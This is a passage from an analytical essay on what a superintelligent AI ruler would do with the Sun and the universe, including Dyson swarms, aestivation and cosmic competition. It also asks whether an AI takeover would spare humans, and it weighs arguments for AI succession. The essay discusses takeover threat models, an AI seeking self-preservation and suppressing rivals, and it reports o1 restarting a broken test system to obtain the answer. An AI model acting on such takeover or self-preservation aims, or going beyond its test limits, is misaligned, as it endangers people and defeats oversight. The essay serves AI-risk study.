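Here M is the black hole's mass, k is Boltzmann's constant, G sets the strength of gravity, ħ sets the scale of quantum effects, and c is the speed of light. A black hole with the mass of the Sun has an entropy of about 10⁷⁷ k. The Sun itself contains about 10⁵⁷ protons and neutrons, with 11 to 21 k of entropy for each, so its total is only about 10⁵⁸ k.

A Dyson swarm would produce far less entropy than the black hole. According to Sandberg and colleagues, the Sun turns only 0.07% of its mass into light over its lifetime. If a swarm caught all that light and the energy ended up as heat at room temperature, it would produce about 3 × 10⁶⁴ k of entropy, less than a trillionth as much.

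The Sun is too light to collapse into a black hole by itself, so the ruler would have to drop it into an existing one. It would choose a big one, because a black hole's entropy grows with the square of its mass. The black hole at the centre of the Milky Way is about four million times as heavy as the Sun. Dropping the Sun into it would add about eight million times as much entropy as turning the Sun into a black hole of its own.

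*Replacing Anthropy with entropy* (2008) finds that matter falling into black holes produces vastly more entropy than any other known source. Because this already happens in nature, an entropy-maximising ruler would need intelligence mainly to move stars around. Egan and Lineweaver estimate that the giant black holes at the centres of galaxies hold about 3 × 10¹⁰⁴ k of entropy, compared with 10⁸¹ k for all the stars in the observable universe. *A New Census of the Universe's Entropy* (2024) finds that giant black holes that did not form from stars could hold even more, if they exist.

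Even that might hardly change the universe's final entropy, though the ruler could make it rise sooner. The universe's expansion carries distant galaxies away so fast that light leaving them now will never reach us. The boundary beyond which this happens, the cosmic event horizon, has its own entropy. Egan and Lineweaver estimate it at 2.6 × 10¹²² k, about 10¹⁹ times the entropy of everything inside, and expect it to level off not far above that figure whatever anyone does.

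### Power and the dismantling of Mercury

A ruler that wanted to capture as much energy as possible would build a Dyson swarm. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) describes how to make one from Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to show how easily an advanced civilisation could spread through the universe, which makes it more puzzling that we see no aliens.

Half of Mercury's mass, spread over a sphere the size of its orbit, would come to 3.9 kilograms per square metre, the weight of a sheet of iron half a millimetre thick. That is ample material for mirrors that focus sunlight on engines or solar cells.

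The project starts with robots and one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power a launcher that throws rock and metal into space, where factories turn half of it into solar collectors. The collectors beam power back to Mercury, so the launcher can throw more material.

Sunlight at Mercury's distance delivers about 9,000 watts per square metre, so the first panels receive 9 gigawatts. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of this becomes usable power and that a tenth of that, or 300 megawatts, goes into launching. Lifting a kilogram off Mercury takes about 9 megajoules, so the launcher can send up 33 kilograms a second. In five years that amounts to 5.3 million tonnes, enough for 670 square kilometres of collectors.

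Armstrong and Sandberg allow five years for turning material into collectors and putting them in the right orbit. If we assume for simplicity that everything launched in a five-year round starts work at the end of it, each round multiplies the collecting area by 670, and six rounds are enough to surround the Sun. Their own calculation gives 31 years and 85 days for dismantling Mercury, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years. That is far less than the 204 years Nachtrieb and Smith found for growth of 15% a year.

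The result doesn't depend much on how efficient the machines are. If they were a hundred times less efficient, each round would multiply the area by only 6.7, but 20 rounds would still reach the area needed within about a century.

Heat is a more serious obstacle. Armstrong and Sandberg mention the difficulty of cooling Mercury's core, but their schedule doesn't allow for it. Lifting the whole planet takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, and their assumptions put nine times as much energy into processing and waste. If all of that extra energy were released as heat at Mercury's surface during the last four years of the schedule, the surface would have to reach about 13,000 K to radiate it away. No machine would survive that temperature, which is more than twice that of the Sun's surface. A real project would have to do most of the processing in space and would probably take much longer, though even 10,000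 years is short compared with the roughly five billion years the Sun has left.

The finished swarm would supply about 1.3 × 10²⁶ watts, six trillion times what humanity uses now. It would also block nearly all of the Earth's sunlight, unless the ruler left a gap. A ruler who cared only about capturing power would have no reason to prefer running simulated cities over running electric heaters.

The ruler would then want other stars. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that six hours of the Sun's output could launch 1.5 billion probes at 80% of the speed of light, two for each of 762 million galaxies. Each probe would carry a 30-gram machine that could build copies of itself from local materials, and a fusion rocket for slowing down. Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the weakest part of the plan. If the machine had to weigh 500 tonnes, the launch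 would take 11,400 years of the Sun's output instead of six hours.

Maximising power also differs from maximising the total energy a civilisation ever uses. If a ruler found a way to turn a tenth of the Sun's mass into energy in one year, it would have 6 × 10³⁸ watts, about 14 times the output of all the stars in the Milky Way. It would rank above Type III on the Kardashev scale for that year, but it would no longer have the Sun as a source of energy afterwards.

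### Computation and the colder universe

A ruler that wanted to maximise computation might save most of its energy instead. Erasing one bit of information at a temperature T takes at least

E = kT ln 2

of energy, a limit that the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out in 1961. At 20°C this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. In principle a computer can do most of its work without erasing anything, but it still has to erase its errors.

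The minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information falls as the surroundings get colder. The faint radiation that fills space is now at 2.7 K, and in about 1.4 trillion years space will cool to a final temperature of roughly 3 × 10⁻³⁰ K. Sandberg and colleagues concluded that a joule saved until then could power 10³⁰ times as many erasures as it can now. By that reckoning, converting the Earth's mass to energy in the far future would power more computing than converting the whole observable universe today.

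They suggested that this might be why we see no aliens. Advanced civilisations may have claimed their territory and then aestivated, a biological term for sleeping through a hot summer. Waiting for the lowest temperature would be impractical, because in their most extreme case the computer would need 100 quadrillion years to shed the heat from each erasure. They think it more realistic to start computing at 10⁻⁸ K, about 270 billion years from now.

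A ruler that planned to wait would still have to collect matter early, because the expansion of the universe is carrying other galaxies out of reach. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that colonists travelling at almost the speed of light could send back enough matter to multiply the mass of our supercluster, a large group of galaxies, by about 2,700. Moving it would use up more than 90% of the mass they reached. The ruler could let ordinary stars keep shining, because they lose so little mass that way. An entropy maximiser would want very heavy stars to collapse into black holes, but an energy maximiser might try to stop such stars from forming, because the black holes would lock up matter it could have used.

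Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argue that such a ruler would have no reason to wait. In their view, Sandberg and colleagues wrongly assume that a computer uses up energy, when it uses up free energy. Erasing errors produces entropy that must go somewhere, but any matter below its maximum entropy can absorb it, and such matter is plentiful.

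Suppose a ruler has a litre of water at 80°C and another at 20°C. An engine running between them can power a computer's erasures and put the entropy into the cooler litre, until both are at the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase is

N = ΔS / (k ln 2)

where ΔS is the water's maximum entropy for its total energy, minus its entropy at the start. For these two litres, N is about 4 × 10²⁴. The temperature of space isn't in the formula, because none of the heat goes there, so keeping the water for a trillion years would gain nothing.

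Waiting pays only after the ruler has taken control of all the matter it can reach and brought it all to one temperature. Let C be the heat capacity of that matter, T₁ its temperature and T₂ the temperature of space. The number of bits it can still erase is

N = (C / (k ln 2)) × (T₁/T₂ − 1 − ln(T₁/T₂))

The last bracket equals 6.7 if space is ten times colder than the matter and 992 if it is a thousand times colder, so at that stage the ruler would benefit from waiting.

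Bennett and colleagues have the better argument, because today's universe is full of hot stars and cold dust. But their ruler would want more matter than the one that sleeps. It could use even cold, inert matter to build containers, trap some of today's background radiation in them and exploit the temperature difference later. Bennett and colleagues conclude that the cooling of the universe is another reason to control as much of it as possible. So the ruler would seize matter as early as it could, whether or not it waited before computing.

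### Persistence and patience

A ruler that wanted to last as long as possible would use energy far more slowly. The Sun releases about 1.2 × 10⁴⁴ joules over a life of some ten billion years. If the ruler could store the Sun's fuel and use only 20 trillion watts, humanity's present rate, the same energy would last about 2 × 10²³ years. The ruler's rating on the Kardashev scale would stay at 0.73.

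It would also accept long delays to avoid disaster. Suppose it could finish a project in 30 years with a 1% chance of destroying itself, or in 1,000 years with no such chance. Bostrom would count the slower option as a small loss, because good lives would start later. A ruler that cared only about surviving would lose nothing, since the years it spent waiting would count as much as any others.

Before building a more capable AI, the ruler would need to be confident that the new AI wouldn't replace it. This is the alignment problem with the ruler in humanity's place, and it puts the ruler close to the position of the people Verdon calls decels. "Accelerate or die" would persuade the ruler only if going slowly were more dangerous than going fast.

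Waiting can pay even for a ruler that wants to expand quickly. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, compares a probe that leaves now at a speed v₁ with a faster one that leaves after a delay d at a speed v₂. Over a distance L, the later probe arrives first if

L/v₁ − L/v₂ > d

On a journey of a billion light-years at close to the speed of light, going faster by one part in a billion saves about a year, so it is worth waiting up to a year to gain that speed.

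A patient ruler could still be dangerous to others. It would want to keep copies of itself in many places, so that no single accident could destroy it, and to prevent rivals from growing strong. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest that a civilisation with no other use for the universe might still fill it with "police probes" to stop anyone else from using it. Nothing in the ruler's goal would make it as careful about our survival as about its own.

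### Many competitors and no ruler

Without a ruler, competition could lead to a different result from any of these plans. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998), the economist Robin Hanson treats space as a desert with a few oases, such as stars. Colonists land at an oasis, grow for a while, then send out "seeds" to settle others. Nobody can enforce property rights, so each oasis goes to whoever arrives first.

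Suppose seeds travel at half the speed of light and each journey is ten light-years, which takes 20 years. Colonists who stay at each star for ten years advance ten light-years every 30 years. Those who stay for 1,000 years need 1,020 years to go as far. After 10,000 years, the hasty colonists are more than 3,000 light-years from home, and the patient ones have gone less than 100. The colonists who move fastest therefore end up occupying the frontier, whatever the first colonists valued.

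Life at the frontier would be harsh. Hanson calculates that, in the end, only one of the seeds a colony launches survives to settle a new oasis. If colonies could regularly found more than one new colony each, some would give up part of that growth to travel faster and would pull ahead of the rest.

Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Colonists would use whatever gave a quick return and move on. Collecting most of a star's light might take too long to be worthwhile. That could explain why a survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars found none with 1% or more of its light blocked.

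This result is awkward for e/acc because free competition would select for speed and might leave most of the energy unused. But the result depends on how long a Dyson swarm takes to build. If 31 years is about right, stopping to build one could easily produce enough additional and better seeds to make up for the delay. If the heat problem stretches construction to thousands of years, the frontier would have moved on long before the swarm was finished.

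Armstrong and Sandberg doubt that selection would have time to work. Their probes fly straight to distant galaxies instead of hopping from star to star, so there might be only two steps between the founders and their most distant colonies. The founders' goals could then survive almost unchanged, whether those goals were good or bad.

Strong competitors might also become rulers. Sandberg finds that when two groups start racing to claim the universe at the same time and can see each other's plans, the one with more resources can take everything by sending faster probes to the same targets. Sandberg assumes that groups can keep what they have claimed because an owner can threaten to burn its resources before an invader gets them, but this threat wouldn't deter a ruler that wants those resources burned.

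Hanson (2008) argues that how our descendants treat their environment depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. That era could be short. One commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* (Effective Altruism Forum) points out that a weak country could overtake the leading power by starting a Dyson swarm first. At the growth rate in the Mercury example, a rival with a thousand times as much equipment would still be behind if it started five and a half years later.

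## What people would keep after a takeover

A ruler that surrounded the Sun with collectors could darken the Earth. It could also let the Earth keep its sunlight, and many e/acc supporters assume it would because it would give up very little energy by doing so.

### The price of sparing the Earth

The Sun shines in every direction, and the Earth catches only the light that falls on its disc. If r is the Earth's radius and d its distance from the Sun, its share of the Sun's output is

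πr² / 4πd² = 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or a little under half a billionth, as Nachtrieb and Smith calculate. People could survive on much less. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would keep eight billion bodies going, as Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, points out. The last column of the table applies each share to a fortune of $170 billion.

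| What the ruler leaves for people | Share of the Sun's output | Same share of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|
| All the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | $77 |
| The power humanity uses today | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.9 cents |
| Enough to run eight billion bodies | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.04 cents |

Leaving a gap in the swarm would take some engineering. If the collectors orbited at Mercury's distance, the hole would have to be about 860,000 kilometres wide for the whole Sun to shine on the whole Earth. It would let out about 30,000 times as much light as the Earth needs, and the ruler would want more collectors further out to catch the rest. If the swarm used its power where it collected it, its waste heat would also bring the Earth about as much energy as the Sun does now. With sunlight as well, the Earth would become roughly 50°C hotter, so the ruler would have to build a heat shield too. None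 of this would be hard for something that had taken Mercury apart, but people would not survive if the ruler ignored them.

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* suggests that keeping people alive, perhaps only in shelters, would mainly delay an AI ruler's expansion, probably by less than a month, which is under a ten-billionth of a billion years. Sparing the Earth's environment as well would use more, but probably still less than a billionth of the ruler's resources. Scanning people's brains and running them as simulations would use the least, perhaps a trillionth, but Redwood Research counts this as death for anyone who would not have agreed to it.

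### Why a low price may not help

Yudkowsky was answering e/acc supporters who say that superintelligences will leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, had about $170 billion, but he would not send a stranger $77 merely because he would never miss it. Likewise, a superintelligence would need some reason to spare the Earth, even if doing so meant giving up very little.

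Yudkowsky's argument also assumes that at least one AI would want all the sunlight. He expects this because companies train AI to solve hard problems, which takes persistence. For example, in a 2024 hacking test, the computer that OpenAI's o1 was supposed to break into failed to start, so the model found a way to start it and had it print the answer. An easygoing AI would be less profitable, and might build a more ambitious one to do its work. The argument doesn't need this assumption if the ruler's goal is to capture energy, because that goal already includes the last half-billionth of the Sun's light, the share that reaches Earth.

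In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares gives two more reasons why an indifferent AI would not leave people alone. It could burn living things as fuel, and people who had built one superintelligence might build another to compete with it. The AI would gain little from the fuel, since all life on Earth holds about as much energy as the Sun gives out in 50 microseconds. The second reason is more serious, but a commenter replied that several AI guards for every person would take very little of the AI's resources.

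### Trade

People might give the ruler a reason by producing something it wanted. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, considers an AI that cares nothing for human welfare and is too strong for anyone to punish. It can take everything people have, but they will then produce less in future. Let S be what it gains by taking everything now, s what it can take in each later year, and T what it would get each year from a tax that left people able to work. If it values next year's gains at a fraction δ of this year's, it should choose the tax when

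δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

If S is 100, s is 10 and T is 40, the tax is better for any AI that values next year at least two-thirds as much as this year. Thompson expects an AI with no natural lifespan to be at least that patient. If several AIs ruled different places, people could also move to the one that took least.

This works only if the ruler can't get more by replacing the people. Humanity uses 20 trillion watts, but solar panels that covered the Earth and turned a third of its sunlight into electricity would supply nearly 3,000 times as much. A ruler that cared only about energy would therefore prefer the panels to taxing people, even at 100%.

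Thompson relies partly on comparative advantage, the principle that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. Yudkowsky replies that the principle assumes both countries continue to exist. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but their work was often worth less than their hay, and many went to the slaughterhouse.

Trade would protect people mainly in the early years after a takeover, while the AI still needed them to build and repair its machines. Even then they might not be free. Thompson accepts that the same reasoning could make the AI a rational slave-owner that kept people healthy enough to work.

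### A ruler that suspects a test

One unusual argument for sparing people could work even on an AI that cared only about energy. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (Matolcsi, 2024) proposes that if humanity ever builds a safe superintelligence and settles the universe, it should run many simulations of AI takeovers and give ten real planets to each simulated AI that spares its people. An AI that had just seized power couldn't be sure whether its own world was real, so it might spare people in case it was in one of these simulations.

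Let q be the probability it gives to being in such a test. Sparing the Earth gains ten planets if it is, and costs one if it isn't, so it should spare the Earth when

10q > 1 − q

which is true if q is above 1/11, or about 9%. An energy maximiser has a further reason to take the offer, since a simulated Sun would give it no real energy.

Soares objected that the survivors wouldn't know what each AI wanted as its reward, but that would hardly be a problem with this AI. He also thought humanity's success might be as unlikely as winning 75 coin tosses in a row, a chance of one in 4 × 10²². Successful civilisations would then be too rare to offer the others much. Matolcsi doesn't believe the odds are that bad.

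Among the arguments that don't require the ruler to care about people, this one holds up best if the ruler's only goal is to capture energy. It is still unreliable, because the ruler would have to think such tests likely, expect the testers to keep their promise, and bind itself to spare people before it became smart enough to find out whether its world was real.

### Slight kindness

A real AI might not be so single-minded. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied to Soares that training produces messy preferences, and there are many ways an AI could come to care a little about the civilisation that made it. People spend money on protecting the environment and honouring gods they don't believe in, and a trillionth of humanity's resources is only about $100 a year. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano therefore put the chance that an AI takeover would kill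 billions of people at around 50% instead of 99%.

Soares thinks that making an AI care about people even slightly, in the right way, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. An AI that was fond of something roughly like humans might remake us to suit its taste. Verdon compares useful AI to wolves that people bred into dogs. That comparison is less reassuring if people are in the wolves' position, since breeders who loved dogs also produced pugs that struggle to breathe.

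Redwood Research estimates about an 85% chance that an AI that took over would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, but it thinks small motives would fail to do so about a fifth of the time. Including deaths from the takeover itself and other causes, it expects about half of all people to die, with a 25% chance of extinction. These are guesses, and one reader put the chance that the AI would care even a little at no more than 10–15%.

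An AI's small motive to be kind to people is most likely to fail when the AI is in a hurry. An AI with no rivals would lose almost nothing by waiting a month, but one in a close race with others could lose everything. Christiano thought conflict between AIs was the most likely reason for humanity to die out after a takeover. This is a problem for Verdon's plan to keep AI safe by having many evenly matched competitors, because kindness would be riskiest for AIs in that position.

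An AI ruler whose only goal was capturing energy would have no kindness toward people. If energy were only its strongest goal, it would spare people as long as it valued them at more than half a billionth of the Sun's energy and nothing rushed it.

If the takeover spared Earth, people could keep their homes, families and religions. Many would want little else, though they would depend on a ruler they could not remove. Humanity would still have lost the rest of the universe, which Bostrom and Ord would count as an existential catastrophe. E/acc's founders can reply that this would be no loss if whatever took the rest of the universe was valuable.

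### Would the successors be conscious?

The *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* call intelligences without consciousness "zombies" and predict that they will be at a thermodynamic disadvantage. Philosophers use the word for an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a conscious person but has no experiences. Such a zombie would do the same work for the same energy, so it couldn't be at a disadvantage. Verdon and Bayeslord must mean that a system without consciousness would be less capable, but they don't explain why.

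They could be right. Consciousness may be what happens when any system combines enough information about itself and the world, in which case every very capable AI would have it. But if there are other ways to do the same job, competition will favour whichever uses the fewest resources. Eyes are useful, but they take energy to run, and fish species that have lived in dark caves for long enough have lost them.

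Chess programs already beat every human player, though few people think the programs enjoy winning. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls it a common misconception that a misaligned AI would have to be conscious to be dangerous. If the paper is right, an AI could take over the world without having any conscious experience.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined that such competition could lead digital workers to hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised modules, until no part of the economy was complex enough to be conscious. The economy could go on producing marvels that benefited nobody, which Bostrom called a Disneyland without children. Hsu's imaginary aliens, who judged our progress by how much of the Sun's output we captured, could not tell from that measure whether anyone was still conscious. An energy-maximising ruler wouldn't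 need to know either, and would keep its successors conscious only if that helped it capture more energy.

The successors could be conscious and still not have good lives. If pain is a warning of threats to persistence, as Verdon thinks, a mind built to survive fierce competition might feel a lot of it.

Verdon also hopes that people and machines will live in symbiosis, each valuing the other's persistence. But symbiosis can preserve a partner without preserving much of what it was. Mitochondria, the parts of our cells that release energy from food, descend from bacteria that once lived on their own, and they have lasted inside other cells for more than a billion years. Those bacteria probably had well over a thousand genes, while human mitochondria have 37 and can't live outside our cells. This would be a success by the standard of persistence, but few people would want it for their descendants.

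### Land's future without people

Land sees no place for people after a takeover, not even a junior one. In *The no-human future*, published in June 2026, Lê argues that white supremacists and Silicon Valley investors both misread Land, because both want some kind of future for humans. Lê describes Land's original thought as an "ecstatic philosophy of human extinction".

Lê finds one motive behind all of Land's changes of politics, to attack the human habit of treating the universe as if it revolved around us. In about 1988 Land thought a revolt against capitalism would do this best. By 1993 he had decided that capitalism would do it better by itself, because its technology was leading to a superintelligence that would show how limited human minds are. Mind Matters' *Future?* (2026) quotes the end of Lê's essay, which says that the prospect of nothing human surviving the near future is for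 Land "something joyous". Land values knowledge of reality without human distortions, and the most that people can do for it is get out of the way.

Lê makes Land seem more consistent than most accounts do, and Land is franker than e/acc's investors about the harm the process might do. But the universe doesn't revolve around machines any more than it revolves around us, so our not being at its center is no reason to prefer them. Denyse O'Leary, who writes for Mind Matters and believes that humans are exceptional, summarizes the reasoning roughly as follows: living things are elaborate machines, death ends everything, and so the machines that replace us will be better. Someone could accept the first two claims and still reject the third. Land's own goal is also at risk if the machines that replace us aren't conscious, since no one would then be aware of the knowledge they held.

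### Sutton's case for accepting successors

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta who helped found reinforcement learning, has a gentler view. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2025 that AI or technologically augmented humans would inevitably succeed us. His reasons were that no single authority runs the world, that researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time.

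In Sutton's account, the universe went from dust to stars, then to planets, then to life, and is now moving from life to things that someone designed. Living things can copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas designers can understand their creations and improve them. Sutton wants people to be proud of this change, and says we can choose whether to see AI systems as our offspring or as strangers. In *The future of AI*, a talk given in February 2026, he recommended "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

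The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel, accepted all four reasons but did not find them comforting. He said that the Nazis were human too, and that nobody would happily hand the future to a new generation of them. Patel suggested giving AI good values, as parents try to do with children. Sutton doubted that there were any values everyone could agree on, and thought it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future develop the way one wants.

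Patel has the stronger argument. Parents accept that their children will outlive them and hold strange opinions, but they don't expect their children to force them out of their homes. Sutton's four reasons also don't cover when succession will happen or what kind of successor will win, which people can still influence. Yudkowsky and Soares object to building superhuman minds next year, but even they hope that such minds will eventually "fill the stars with fun and wonder", a line that Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine* quotes from their book.

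### Consent

Near the end of the interview, Sutton conceded that change should be voluntary and not imposed on people. This is hard to reconcile with his first reason, because if succession is inevitable and nobody can stop it, it will happen to people who refuse as well as to those who agree.

Most people would probably refuse to be replaced by AI. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a private meeting in New York in September 2025 about creating a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace them. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the meeting that AI should remain a tool. The organiser, Dan Faggella, called him brave and said this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) notes that some supporters of succession explicitly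 oppose human suffering and destruction but are still open to digital species replacing humanity as we know it.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that an AI takeover would be an ethical catastrophe partly because it would disenfranchise every human being. That would be true even if the AI treated people well and had a wonderful life itself. Similarly, seizing a family's house wrongs the family even if the new owner enjoys living there.

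After a takeover, people would have no second chance to change what they disliked, which is a good reason to ask their permission first. Supporters of succession can answer that nobody asked the world's permission for the Industrial Revolution either, and Sutton adds that most people already have little influence over governments or nuclear weapons. But people who disliked what industry did to them could later form unions, vote and change the law.

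Asking people wouldn't have to give everyone a veto. Anyone who wanted to merge with machines could do so, and the rest could keep the Earth. A commenter on *On Eating the Sun* expects that under any roughly democratic system most people would choose to go on living on Earth in their own bodies, and many would want children. The successors would have to give up only half a billionth of the Sun's output, so a successor that refused would have a weak claim to be worthy. But it would have to care what people wanted, and Yudkowsky points out that someone who knew how to build an AI that cared wouldn't need to rely on the solar system being large.
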